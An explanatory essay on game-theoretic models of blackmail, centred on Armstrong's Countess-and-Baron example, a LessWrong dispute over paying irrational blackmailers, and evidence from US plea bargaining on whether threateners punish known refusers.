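# Do Blackmailers Leave Known Refusers Alone? Rationality and Irrationality in Models of Blackmail

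## The Countess, the Baron and the disputed exception

Blackmail is a demand for money or some other benefit, backed by a threat to reveal damaging information if the target refuses. It is one form of extortion, the wider practice of getting something from people by threatening them. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, groups the two together in its reference page *Blackmail / Extortion*. Writers on game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose) have often used "blackmail" for both.

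The theory seems to imply that potential victims should never pay and should make sure everyone knows it. If a blackmailer who wants money can tell that someone will refuse, threatening her wastes his effort and exposes him to risk, so he should leave her alone. This advice may well be right, but it assumes that blackmailers are sensible enough to act this way. In 2010, a few people on LessWrong disagreed about that assumption in three short comments under a post about an imaginary Countess and the Baron who blackmails her.

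### Threats and offers

Game theorists here treat a threat as a declared plan to harm someone (the target) unless she complies, where carrying out the plan would also leave the threatener worse off. An offer is also conditional ("if you pay me, I will give you this vase"), but it differs from a threat in how it changes the default, meaning what would have happened if the person making the offer or threat had done nothing. An offer keeps the default and adds an option, so the target loses nothing by declining, whereas a threat removes the default and leaves the target only options that are worse for her than being left alone.

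*Extortion and trade negotiations*, an online post, describes this as a sequence of moves. The blackmailer either lets the default happen or makes a threat. The target then surrenders or resists, and if she resists, the blackmailer either carries out the threat or drops it. Surrender must be the blackmailer's best outcome, since otherwise he has no reason to threaten her, and it must leave the target worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat must leave the blackmailer worse off than dropping it, and worse off than never having made it. A man who could sell the Countess's letters to a newspaper at a good price fails this last condition. He would publish anyway, so his proposal to her is closer to an offer to hold back for a fee.

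*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from a trade, because both parties do better when the target pays than when the blackmailer carries out his threat. But payment looks like a deal that benefits everyone only when compared with that worst case, since the target loses money relative to the default.

The default isn't always obvious. A lifeguard who asks a drowning swimmer for a thousand dollars is literally threatening to do nothing, but most people would still call it extortion, presumably because they take rescue as the default. The case of the Countess is easier, since by default the Baron keeps quiet and nobody pays.

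### Why a threat is hard to believe

If the target refuses, the blackmailer has already failed to get his money, and carrying out the threat would add a second loss. Why would he carry it out? And if he wouldn't, why should the target pay?

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) put this difficulty at the centre of the subject. Daniel Ellsberg delivered the text as a lecture on 10 March 1959, when he was a young economist, twelve years before he became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers. It opened a series of Lowell lectures called *The Art of Coercion*. In a letter to the *Crimson*, Harvard's student newspaper, Ellsberg insisted that all six lectures were an abstract analysis of threats in bargaining, not a commentary on the news.

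His model has two choices on each side. The target can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish it. Punishing is, as a rule, costly or irrational for the threatener, and this gives a threat what Ellsberg called a built-in implausibility. The threatener does not have to remove all doubt. He has to make punishment plausible enough that the target prefers to comply, and Ellsberg listed four ways of doing it:

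- The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, for instance by leaving the letters with an agent who has orders to publish them unless the money arrives.
- He can put up a forfeit, something he will lose if he backs down, so that punishing becomes the cheaper course.
- He can make the target unsure what would be rational for him.
- He can appear to be irrational, or actually be so. Ellsberg's example was Hitler.

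Binding and forfeits change what the threatener will do. The other methods change only what the target believes, except that real madness also changes what the threatener will do. Ellsberg called successful blackmail an art. He did not think logic could settle which threats succeed, because the outcome depends on how the people involved estimate the payoffs and risks.

Tim Harford's *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), a column reprinted from the magazine *Slate*, describes a bank robbery of December 1958. A "little old lady" put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and handed the teller a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it unless she got the money. A quick-thinking teller might have refused, since throwing acid after a refusal would have gained the woman nothing except a longer sentence, and her best move would have been to try another bank. The teller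 paid. When the police caught the woman at a later robbery, the glass contained tap water. Harford concludes that tellers lose little by complying, since the money is not theirs, and that a small doubt about the robber's sanity does much to make the threat effective. He also passes on a point from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner about blackmail in the narrow sense. One reason why revealing the secret would hurt the blackmailer is that the victim then has nothing more to lose by going to the police, which exposes the blackmailer to prison.

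In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two things that can go wrong with a threat. Writing about American promises to defend other countries, he observed that announcing an intention does not make it true, and that even a true announcement does not always convince. Nations have bluffed, and they have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds.

The standard remedy is commitment. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance how an agent will act in each situation it may face. A commitment is a policy that the agent will follow even when breaking it would be better for the agent at the time. LessWrong writers call this "precommitment." A blackmailer with a commitment has solved the first of Schelling's problems, but he still has to get the target to believe him.

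### The Baron's four tactics

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) describes what happens when the blackmailer has solved both. The model came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had presented it at a decision theory workshop at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he co-founded. Armstrong wrote it up as he understood it and took responsibility for any errors.

The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity. The Baron can reveal it or stay silent, and the Countess can pay him or not. Armstrong measured the results in utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Exposure lowers each one's utility by 100, and a payment moves 10 units from the Countess to the Baron.

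| Payoffs (Baron, Countess) | She pays | She does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) |
| He stays silent | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |

The threat is hard to believe because, in each column, the Baron does better by keeping quiet. If the Countess has paid, he gets 10 by staying silent and −90 by revealing; if she has refused, he gets 0 and −100. A Baron who decides only when the moment comes will therefore keep quiet, and a Countess who knows this will not pay.

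A Baron who can commit has more options. He chooses what Armstrong calls a "tactic", a policy for this one game that specifies his response to each move the Countess might make. With two possible responses to each of her two moves, he has four tactics.

| Tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Result (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Do not pay | (0, 0) |
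| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Do not pay | (−100, −100) |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Do not pay | (0, 0) |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | (10, −10) |

Paying helps the Countess only under the blackmail tactic. She then loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she pays. The Baron compares the four results and picks blackmail because it is the only tactic that leaves him better off than silence.

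This could lead to an infinite regress, since each of them has to predict someone who is predicting them. Armstrong's Baron avoids it by assuming, whenever he considers a tactic, that the Countess would correctly see him as someone with that tactic. He then works out her best reply, and stops after doing this four times.

If everything goes to plan, the Baron never reveals anything. Armstrong drew from this the strange conclusion that it makes no difference how much carrying out the threat would hurt the Baron. He could promise to burn down his own palace as well, and if he could really commit to it, he would lose nothing by promising. This depends on the Countess being certain to pay. If there is any chance that she refuses, the Baron has to count the 100 again, and the argument about choosing targets starts from there.

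The Countess does not need to be certain that the Baron will carry out his threat. Suppose she trusts him to stay silent if she pays, and thinks he will reveal the affair with probability *p* if she refuses. She loses 100*p* on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so she does better to pay whenever *p* is above one in ten. A Baron who seems slightly unhinged might convince her that *p* is that high without making any commitment, much as the woman with the glass did.

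One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* objected that Armstrong had simply given the Baron the ability to commit credibly to something he would clearly rather not do, which is extremely difficult in real situations. The objection is fair as a point about real blackmailers, but the model still correctly describes what follows if someone does have that ability.

### Superior epistemic vantage

According to Armstrong, the Baron needs to act after the Countess, so that he can respond to her choice but she cannot respond to his. He also needs to be able to commit to a tactic, and she needs to find the commitment plausible. Yudkowsky called the resulting position "superior epistemic vantage".

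The Baron chooses a rule by asking how the Countess would respond to each rule he might adopt, but she never asks the matching question about herself. She assumes that nothing about her can change his rule and picks the best response to it. Her reasoning is correct given that assumption, and the Baron's whole advantage comes from knowing that she makes it.

Armstrong also wrote the Countess and the Baron as simple computer programs with access to each other's code, so that each could see the other's policy correctly, a condition called transparency. The Baron's program first checks that the Countess's program would treat his behaviour as fixed. It then runs her program on each of the four tactics and selects the one with the highest payoff for him. The Countess's program works out only which tactic the Baron's program selects, then decides whether to pay. The two programs predict each other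 correctly, but Armstrong conceded that they would do badly against other kinds of opponent and might run forever.

He compared the Baron's position with Omega's in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Omega, an extremely good predictor, puts a million pounds in a box if it predicts you will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts you will take a second box too. Omega's choice depends on yours, but you can't make yours depend on Omega's, so you can only accept the rule and choose.

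Two people cannot hold this position over each other, because each would have to be right that the other takes their behaviour as fixed, while also adjusting to the other. But a third person can hold it over the Baron. Armstrong gave the Countess a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who tells the Baron he will shoot him if he chooses blackmail or blabbermouth. If the Baron has to take the Archduke's rule as given, blackmail is no longer his best tactic. Another commenter thought the Archduke needed no special vantage for this, only the means to make one outcome unacceptable to the Baron and a way to let both parties know. This objection has some merit, because the word "epistemic" suggests that the Baron knows more than the Countess, but in the version with programs they both know everything relevant. A different commenter made a similar point and called the advantage instrumental.

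Armstrong's first version of the post left the Countess stuck in the lower position. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the workshop had concluded only that a Countess "designed a particular way" is open to blackmail. The Baron wins if he happens to have the superior vantage, he wrote, but nothing guarantees that he will have it, and the Countess can just decide not to pay, whatever the Baron does. He thought the most likely resolution was "respond to offers, not to threats". Armstrong replied that he had oversimplified for presentation, and that nobody yet had a decision procedure that reliably did what Yudkowsky recommended. Another commenter thought that the slogan was already good enough for rational agents with full knowledge of each other, but that uncertainty made it hard to apply.

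### The exception

The dispute about irrational blackmailers started from the same idea, that the Countess could refuse. A commenter asked what would stop her from committing in advance never to respond to blackmail. With the payoffs above, this commitment would protect her from the Baron as Armstrong describes him. If he knows that she will refuse, blackmail brings him −100 and silence brings him 0, so he stays silent. She then gets 0 instead of the −10 she would get by complying. This makes her a known refuser, meaning that she will not pay and the blackmailer can tell.

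The commenter saw that flat refusal deters a selective blackmailer, who makes a threat only if the expected gain, given how likely this target is to pay, exceeds the expected cost. It doesn't deter an unresponsive blackmailer, who makes and carries out threats whatever the target's policy is. If the Baron is unresponsive, the Countess loses 100 by refusing and 10 by paying. The commenter therefore suggested a subtler commitment, in which she acts as though she had already committed to whatever course would, in retrospect, have been best to commit to. She would then refuse anyone who would not have threatened a committed refuser, and pay anyone who would have.

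Stated that way, the policy is easy to exploit. A selective Baron who hears of it can make himself unresponsive, by training, an oath or some other mechanism, and collect 10 instead of 0. The commenter anticipated this and excluded blackmailers who made themselves unresponsive only because of the exception. If the Countess refuses to pay such a Baron, becoming unresponsive gets him −100, so he has no reason to do it. The commenter ended with a shorter version, in which the Countess pays only irrational blackmailers who were "never deliberately modified into such by anyone".

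The short form is stricter than the long one. A Baron might have schooled himself in ruthlessness years ago for the sake of a military career, with no thought of blackmail. Under the long version the Countess pays him, because the exception played no part in making him what he is. Under the short version she refuses and loses 100, although refusing him deters nobody. The reasoning seems to support the long version. Either version is demanding for the Countess, who now has to know how the Baron came to be the way he is as well as what he will do. It is also unclear what she should do if a calculating Baron leaves himself as he is and hires a naturally unresponsive man to make the threat, since that man has been selected for his unresponsiveness but not modified to have it.

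The reply that started the disagreement raised a simpler objection, restating the exception as "being blackmailable by any old normal blackmailer". The commenter gave no argument, but probably meant that real blackmailers are not perfectly rational like those in Armstrong's model. They are greedy, desperate or stupid, and nobody made them that way on purpose. If that is enough to make them irrational, the Countess's exception covers nearly everyone who will ever threaten her. She would pay each of them 10, and her commitment to refuse would protect her only from ideal reasoners, whom she will never meet.

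The answer was that most normal blackmailers "don't try to blackmail knowably unblackmailable agents" and so are "insufficiently irrational in the sense used". In this narrow sense, a blackmailer is irrational enough to qualify for payment only if he would threaten the Countess even if he could tell that she would never pay. Bad judgement or a bad temper is not enough. A man may misjudge the police, drink away the proceeds and make his demand at a foolish moment, yet still avoid a target who is sure to refuse. He falls outside the exception, and the Countess can refuse him safely because her refusal keeps him away.

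Neither side offered any evidence, even though the answer makes a factual claim about what "most normal blackmailers" do. That claim also depends heavily on the word "knowably", since a blackmailer cannot pass over a refuser he fails to recognise.

It is still unclear whether ordinary blackmailers leave alone a target who they can tell will refuse. It is also unclear whether "irrational" has to mean having poor judgement in general or being indifferent to this particular target's policy for the exception to make sense. The proposer's reasoning supports the second, narrower meaning, because the only reason to pay a blackmailer was that refusal could not have deterred him, and many people with poor judgement can be deterred. The exception could still be large, though. If ordinary blackmailers threaten known refusers anyway, they are also irrational in the narrow sense, and the Countess would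 again have to pay nearly all of them.

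## The case that blackmailers threaten only those who would pay

A short calculation supports the claim that ordinary blackmailers pass over known refusers. It requires only that blackmailers be selective about their targets, not that they reason perfectly.

### When a threat is worth making

Suppose a blackmailer gains *g* if the target pays. If she refuses, he carries out his threat and loses *r*. He also spends *k* on the attempt whatever she does, which covers his time, his research and the risk of arrest. If *p* now stands for the probability that she pays, the threat brings him on average

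*pg* − (1 − *p*)*r* − *k*

and he should make it only if this total is above zero. That happens when *p* is greater than (*r* + *k*) / (*g* + *r*).

For Armstrong's Baron, *g* is 10 and *r* is 100. He loses nothing by making the threat, so *k* is 0, and *p* has to be above 100/110, or about 91%. If the chance of payment is 95%, he gains 4.5 on average. If it is 90%, he loses 1. He has to be this sure that she will pay because one refusal cancels the profit from ten payments.

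This Baron won't threaten the Countess if he sees even a one in ten chance of her refusing. If she is a known refuser, *p* is 0, so he keeps quiet and she never has to act on her refusal.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) builds a case around this reasoning, called Counterfactual Blackmail. The target is an artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and the blackmailer is a researcher who has its source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop it. On these amounts alone, the threat would be worth making whenever the chance of payment was above 60%. But the researcher in this case is very risk-averse and will release the virus only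 if payment is almost certain.

They then compare an agent that would pay with one that would refuse. The researcher predicts what each would do and blackmails only the one that would pay. Anyone building an agent that might meet such a blackmailer should therefore build one that refuses.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a version with more lopsided amounts, called Mechanical Blackmail. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target, and a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she is quite sure that the target will pay. She need not be risk-averse to be this cautious. One refusal would lose her as much as a thousand payments would earn, so she gains on average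 only if the probability of payment is above about 99.9%.

Critics of Yudkowsky's decision theory can deny that refusing blackmail is rational and still accept that a reputation for refusing keeps blackmailers away. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who disagrees with the 2017 paper, gives an example in which Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, they both suffer. Paying is better for him, and because Stormy knows this, she has reason to blackmail him. If he were irrational enough to expose her anyway, he would be a bad target. Schwarz presents this as standard lore in decision theory, one of several situations in which a person would be better off irrational.

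### Cheap threats and bluffs

The result depends heavily on the Baron's numbers. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Case | *g* | *r* | *k* | The threat is worth making if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's Baron | 10 | 100 | 0 | 91% |
| He demands 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 67% |
| The attempt costs him 5 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Exposure costs him only 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9% |
| He never carries out the threat | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

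A larger demand improves the Baron's gamble if the chance of payment stays the same, but that chance will probably fall. The more he asks for, the more reason the Countess has to refuse, and if he asks for more than 100, she is better off accepting exposure.

Spending more on the attempt raises the chance of payment a blackmailer needs. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a blackmailer can show that he is serious by carrying out part of the threat in advance. If the Baron leaks one of the letters at a cost of 5, he bears that cost even when the Countess gives in, so he now needs a 95% chance of payment. If the leak costs him 10 or more, no target is worth threatening, because even certain payment would leave him without a profit.

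Lowering *r* changes the result most. If the Baron loses only 1 from exposure, he can threaten ten people, have nine refuse, and still come out ahead by 1. A reputation for being difficult is then not enough to protect the Countess unless he believes she is at least ten times as likely to refuse as to pay.

Many real blackmailers may be in this position. A commenter on the LessWrong post *duller blackmail definitions* objected to defining blackmail by its cost to the blackmailer, because unlawful threats between people are "not often very costly to the person making them". The commenter spoke from memory and cited no cases. Still, the Baron is unusual in sharing the Countess's secret. A servant who found the letters would have no reputation of his own to lose by publishing them, and he would mainly risk prison.

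A bluffer, who never carries out his threats, loses even less when a target refuses. He loses only *k*, so the threat is worth making whenever *p* is above *k*/*g*. If the Baron spends 1 on each attempt, he needs a 10% chance of payment. If he spends 0.01, say on a short letter, he needs one chance in a thousand. Writing to a known refuser still wastes a letter, but it is worth skipping a target only if the Baron is almost certain she will refuse.

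A pure bluff does a refuser little harm, though, because the blackmailer never exposes her. A blackmailer who loses little by carrying out his threat, and therefore does so, is more dangerous to her. With *r* at 1, he might threaten a Countess whom he gives a 15% chance of paying, then expose her when she refuses, at a loss of 1 to himself and 100 to her.

The Baron can also bluff some of the time. Suppose the Countess knows he will carry out his threat only 20% of the time. She now loses 20 on average if she refuses and 10 if she pays, so she still has reason to pay. His average loss from a refusal falls from 100 to 20, and the chance of payment he needs to break even falls from 91% to 67%.

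So refusal deters even a perfectly selective blackmailer only if a failed threat leaves him worse off. If he loses nothing by making a threat or abandoning it, he will threaten everyone who has any chance of paying. He will be indifferent about threatening someone certain to refuse, since he would neither gain nor lose by it.

### Simulating a refuser

The argument is strongest if the blackmailer can simulate his target, meaning that he can run an accurate model of her to see how she would respond to any threat before he makes it. If the Countess is a refuser, the simulated Countess refuses the first threat and still refuses when he makes the consequences worse or lowers the price. Nothing he tries on the simulation gets him paid, so he has no reason to approach the real Countess.

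The programs in *The Blackmail Equation* can be used to check this. If the Countess's program returns "do not pay" for each of the Baron's four tactics, then blackmail and blabbermouth bring him −100, while not-a-word and anti-blackmail, under which he stays silent when she doesn't pay, bring him 0. Armstrong did not specify what the Baron does when he finds that the Countess won't treat his behaviour as fixed, but if the Baron compares these payoffs, he leaves her alone.

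The same ability lets the Baron exploit gaps in a target's refusal. Suppose the Countess refuses every demand except those below 5, which she considers too small to fight over. The Baron tries a few amounts on the simulation, finds the limit and demands 4.9. He would also find any weakness in her exception for irrational blackmailers, such as a willingness to pay an unresponsive man whom the Baron has hired.

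None of this helps her against an unresponsive blackmailer, who would ignore the simulation.

### Offers and threats

The Countess shouldn't refuse every conditional proposal, because sellers choose their targets too. Suppose she values a vase at 15 and a dealer would happily sell it for 10. If he knows that she refuses everything, he doesn't call, and she misses a trade that would have gained her 5. The same policy also keeps the Baron from blackmailing her, which spares her a loss of 10.

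In the comments on *The Blackmail Equation*, Yudkowsky advises people to "respond to offers, not to threats". This is meant to give dealers a reason to approach someone, because she considers each offer on its merits, while giving blackmailers no reason to, because she never gives in to a threat. A commenter under the same post found a similar view in the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*, which discusses people disposed to ignore threats. By the commenter's account, Parfit favoured both ignoring threats and keeping promises in a world of transparency. The two policies fit together well, since many trades depend on one party trusting the other to do something later.

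To follow the advice, the Countess has to look past the wording of a proposal. A bank that tells a borrower to keep up the payments or lose the house isn't making a threat in the game theorists' sense, even though it sounds like one, so the advice doesn't cover its demand. Repossession usually earns the bank more than letting the borrower stay for nothing, so *r* is negative, meaning that the bank gains by going ahead. If it recovers 50 from the sale of the house, it gets 50 from a borrower who is certain not to pay. Refusal therefore doesn't deter the bank, and a borrower who treated the demand as blackmail would lose the house.

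A target can also make refusing actually the better choice for her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of someone who announces publicly that she will never give in, so that she would lose her credibility if she did. If the Countess would lose more than 90 in reputation by paying the Baron, on top of the 10 she hands over, she does better to accept exposure. The Baron only has to see that she now has more to lose by paying, and doesn't have to believe that she is unusually stubborn.

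### What has to be true of the blackmailer

The argument that a known refuser is safe relies on four conditions:

- The blackmailer correctly forecasts whether this target will pay.
- He acts on the forecast, and drops the plan if payment is too unlikely.
- He loses by failing, either because carrying out the threat hurts him or because the attempt itself was costly.
- He gains nothing from the way other people react when he carries out the threat.

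Refusing can be the better policy even if the blackmailer's forecast is sometimes wrong. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. A target who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses $1,000,000 but only when the blackmailer makes this mistake, for an average loss of $900. Refusing is therefore slightly better, until the error rate passes 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the target should pay if the error rate is 0.011%. This must be a misprint for 0.11%, because at the printed rate refusing would cost her only $110 on average.

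The Countess can tolerate many more mistakes, because exposure would be only ten times as bad for her as paying. If the Baron always threatens women who would pay, she does better as a refuser as long as he misjudges her less than one time in ten. But being a refuser now carries a risk, because she has to refuse and lose 100 whenever he does misjudge her.

A forecast can also be right about a group without distinguishing between its members. Suppose the Baron has compromising letters from a hundred women and knows that 95 of them would pay, but not which ones. If he threatens them all, he gains 950 from those who pay and loses 500 on those who refuse. He therefore goes ahead and exposes the five refusers, even though he knew how many there would be. If he could identify them, he would leave them out and gain the full 950, so finding out who they are is worth up to 500 to him. A profit-seeking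 blackmailer therefore has a good reason to learn about his targets, though he may not be able to. If ten of the hundred would refuse, threatening everyone would lose him 100 overall. Unless he could tell the women apart, he would then leave them all alone, including the ninety who would pay.

The argument can fail even when the forecast is perfect, because of how other people react. Armstrong's *Blackmail, continued* illustrates this with a common view of American prosecutors, that they pile up charges carrying enormous sentences so that defendants will accept a lesser charge and avoid a trial. On this view, prosecutors occasionally have to take someone who rejects the deal to trial and get the enormous sentence, so that other defendants believe the threat. A defendant who announces in advance that she will reject any deal may therefore make herself the one they choose. Armstrong adds that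 if all defendants reasoned well enough to refuse, prosecutors would have no reason to make the threats.

The Baron could be in the same position. Suppose exposing the Countess would persuade eleven other women to pay him 10 each, and none of them would pay otherwise. He loses 100 by exposing her and gains 110 from the others, so he comes out 10 ahead by threatening a woman he knows will refuse. It might still be safe to spare her if the others could see that her case was unusual, because they wouldn't expect him to spare them too. Otherwise, her safety depends on what they would do as well as on her own policy.

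## The case that ordinary blackmailers threaten refusers anyway

The commenter who said the Countess would end up paying "any old normal blackmailer" gave no reasons, but there are two. Some blackmailers act from anger, habit or spite, and never work out whether a threat is worth making. Others work it out correctly and find that hurting a refuser is worthwhile, because it frightens other people into paying. The Countess can't deter either kind by refusing, so whether she should refuse depends on how many of them there are.

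### Anger, habit and spite

In an online discussion of whether anyone can successfully blackmail a rational agent, one participant gave the example of random thugs who stop you in an alley and leave if you hand over your money. The participant implied that if you instead lectured them on why it makes no sense to threaten someone like you, they would stab you. Another participant imagined a stupid man with a big gun who would give in to threats himself, assumes that everyone else would too, and shoots in a temper when somebody doesn't.

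Neither example quite describes a man who threatens a known refuser. The thugs didn't know their victim would argue, and the gunman would have been wrong about his victim. But the gunman shows how a reputation for refusing can fail, since he judges other people by himself and ignores their reputations.

Anger also changes the blackmailer's calculation. Suppose the Countess's refusal would insult the Baron so badly that he would get satisfaction worth 95 from exposing her. He still loses 100 by exposing her, so his net loss from a refusal is only 5, and he needs a 33% chance of payment, instead of 91%, to make threatening her worthwhile. If the satisfaction is worth more than 100, he gains when she refuses, so he can threaten her however unlikely she is to pay. Strictly speaking, he is then no longer making a threat in the game theorists' sense, because he would enjoy carrying it out, but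 the Countess still loses 100 if he exposes her.

A man who doesn't foresee his own temper may be even more dangerous. He is calm when he chooses his targets and expects to drop the matter if they refuse, so he threatens almost anyone, as a bluffer would. But when someone refuses, he loses his temper and publishes, as if he had bound himself to do so. Even he has no reason, while calm, to spend time threatening a woman who is certain to refuse, but a reputation for merely being difficult won't deter him.

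A doctor working in Finland described something closer to habit in the comments on *Blackmail, continued*. Relatives of elderly patients often threatened the doctor with formal complaints or bad press unless a fairly healthy grandfather went straight from the hospital to a nursing home. The doctor had never given in and had suffered nothing worse than some badmouthing, but the threats continued. This is weak evidence about *known* refusers, because each family had probably never met the doctor before and families lose almost nothing by threatening to complain. The doctor had also sometimes done what people demanded because it was medically right, and worried about the signal this sent.

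### Punishing one target to frighten the rest

Even a calm, intelligent blackmailer may have reason to carry out a threat if other targets are watching. In a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines having to convince twenty targets that he is serious. If one of them resists, he publishes her photographs, and the other nineteen now believe him. He might even want someone to resist, because he would then have to carry out only one threat to get full payment from nineteen people, where he might otherwise have got grudging part-payments from twenty.

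With the Baron's numbers, making an example of one woman has to bring in more than 100 from the others to be worthwhile. Suppose he exposes her and has no intention of exposing anyone else. If this raises each of the others' chances of paying from 40% to 100%, he gains an average of 6 from each, or 114 in all, which leaves him 14 ahead. If they were already 60% likely to pay, he gains only 76 and ends up 24 behind. An example is therefore worth most to a blackmailer whose threats few people believe, such as one who is just starting out.

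This explains why he would carry out a threat after a refusal. He might also threaten a woman he knows will refuse, if other people would notice that he had spared her and might try refusing too. That reason applies to a racketeer who collects from every shop in a street, since the neighbours can see which shop he skips. It hardly applies to the Baron, because nobody else knows that he has a hold over the Countess or would notice if he didn't use it.

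Making an example of someone is also awkward for a blackmailer, because his other targets have to learn that he exposed that person for refusing to pay, and he can't tell them so without admitting to a crime. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how carrying out a threat can help or hurt the threatener. Mafia members may gain respect and school bullies may gain status, but other people may become less willing to cooperate with the threatener, and the target is unlikely to trade with him again. The author guesses that the effect on reputation hurts the threatener in most cases, though "it is far from clear."

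Armstrong's answer depends on how many people there are on each side:

- With one extorter and many targets, threats work well and are hard to resist.
- With many extorters and one target, the advantage moves to the target. A government that faces many possible hostage-takers has good reason to refuse even at great cost, because paying one would encourage the rest, and the hostage-takers have no other government to impress.
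- With many on both sides, the result is hard to predict, and an extorter may attack or hold back for reasons that have nothing to do with the particular target.
- With one on each side, as with the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, there is no audience, and a great deal depends on the individuals.

The Countess and the Baron belong in the last group, as does a servant who finds one packet of letters and never expects to find another. A professional with a drawer full of photographs belongs in the first. One commenter pointed out that a single target can also be an audience, because a blackmailer with several photographs of her can release one to show that he is willing to release the others.

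An audience doesn't help everyone who makes demands. Armstrong contrasts extortion with what he calls brinksmanship, in which someone threatens to wreck a mutually beneficial deal unless he gets better terms. A businessman who does this gets a reputation for it, and people then offer him fewer and worse deals. The targets of extortion can't avoid the extorter, so his reputation still puts pressure on them.

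A commenter asked for a clearer line between the two, and Armstrong proposed a test. A threat is extortion in the post's sense if it would be in the extorter's interest to threaten that target even if he knew that she would never pay and that he would have to carry out the threat to his own detriment.

Armstrong tried the test on Walmart, as a buyer so large that a small supplier can't survive without it. In his example, it costs Walmart $1 to investigate a supplier, and no supplier will sell for less than $10. One supplier asks $10.50. Walmart refuses, publicises the refusal and goes elsewhere, which costs it at least $11. Armstrong called this extortion because Walmart loses at least 50 cents to show other suppliers how hard it bargains. The commenter objected that refusing a supplier does Walmart no harm if it can find another that meets its demands. The commenter also found it odd to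 define extortion by the pursuit of a reputation when the post had said that a reputation for brinksmanship was useless. Armstrong replied that people can walk away from a brinksman, whereas the supplier has nowhere else to go.

As a definition, the test is too narrow to match ordinary speech. A Baron who could blackmail only the Countess would leave her alone if he knew she would refuse, so he fails the test. Yet most people would say he was extorting money from her when she paid. The test is more useful for sorting blackmailers, because those who pass it are the ones a known refuser should worry about.

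### Defendants who refuse a plea bargain

Armstrong cited no evidence that prosecutors make an example of defendants who insist on a trial, but some exists. *An Offer You Can’t Refuse* (2013), a report on federal drug cases by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, draws on interviews with prosecutors and on national sentencing data. Only 3% of federal drug defendants went to trial. In 2012, those who were convicted at trial received 16 years on average, compared with five years and four months for those who pleaded guilty.

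Some of that gap may arise because people who go to trial face more serious charges, so Human Rights Watch also compared first-time defendants who faced a mandatory minimum sentence, had the same offence level and had no weapon involved in their case. The gap was smaller but still large. Those who went to trial got 117.6 months on average, and those who pleaded guilty got 59.5.

The prosecutors' explanations are more relevant here than the averages. They believed they had to carry out a threat once they had made it, both because a defendant who refuses to plead deserves "no mercy" and because future defendants had to take their threats seriously. So the same person can punish a refuser both out of anger and to influence others. Gleeson, a federal judge, gives a similar account in *United States v. Kupa*, where he explained a sentence he had passed. He wrote that prosecutors routinely threaten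 sentences that even they don't consider appropriate, then insist on them after a refusal to show defendants in general that the threats are sincere.

Most of these defendants were not known refusers when the prosecutors first threatened them, but Roy Lee Clay came close to being one. The government offered him ten years on heroin charges and threatened to use his two earlier drug convictions to get a life sentence if he went to trial. He refused, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. The government then knew that he was willing to turn down the offer and face trial, but it made the same offer again. He refused again and lost the second trial. The prosecutors carried out the threat, and he was sentenced to life without parole.

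Lulzim Kupa, the defendant in Gleeson's case, shows why a prosecutor might not take an earlier refusal as final. He refused to plead guilty when he faced a minimum of ten years for distributing cocaine. A few weeks before the trial, the government filed notice of two old marijuana convictions, which exposed him to life in prison. It offered to withdraw the notice if he pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and he accepted and got 11 years. His first refusal didn't come from a policy of refusing, and a larger threat changed his mind.

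The plea-bargain cases are good evidence about organised threateners who can punish with little extra effort and have a steady supply of targets, but poor evidence about a blackmailer with one packet of letters. Prosecutors act openly and, under a 1978 Supreme Court decision, mostly lawfully. They know that more defendants are coming, and they have already charged the current one, so they can't leave her alone without anyone noticing. Not all of them accept that they are making threats. Some insisted to Human Rights Watch that they were rewarding people who pleaded guilty, not punishing those who didn't, which amounts to claiming that the harsher sentence is the default. A commenter on *Blackmail, continued* argued that once a case goes to trial, prosecuting many charges takes little more effort than prosecuting a few. If that is right, even a slight effect on later defendants makes severity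 worthwhile, whereas the Baron has to recover 100.

### Whether refusers could signal themselves and be spared

Armstrong wrote about refusers who follow updateless decision theory, which roughly means that they keep to whatever policy would have been best to choose in advance. He argued that if everyone could read minds and reason perfectly, punishing one of these refusers would not change how other defendants behaved, so the prosecutor would have no reason to do it. Because people can't read minds, he concluded that even a perfect agent of this kind must sometimes give in.

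One person suggested that refusers set up a common fund against blackmail and make their membership obvious. Another objected that ten refusers among a thousand payers would still be vulnerable. A third thought that the proportions didn't matter as long as refusers could credibly distinguish themselves. The best reply was that the blackmailer also has to convince payers that he can tell them from refusers, because otherwise they will see refusers being left alone and expect the same treatment.

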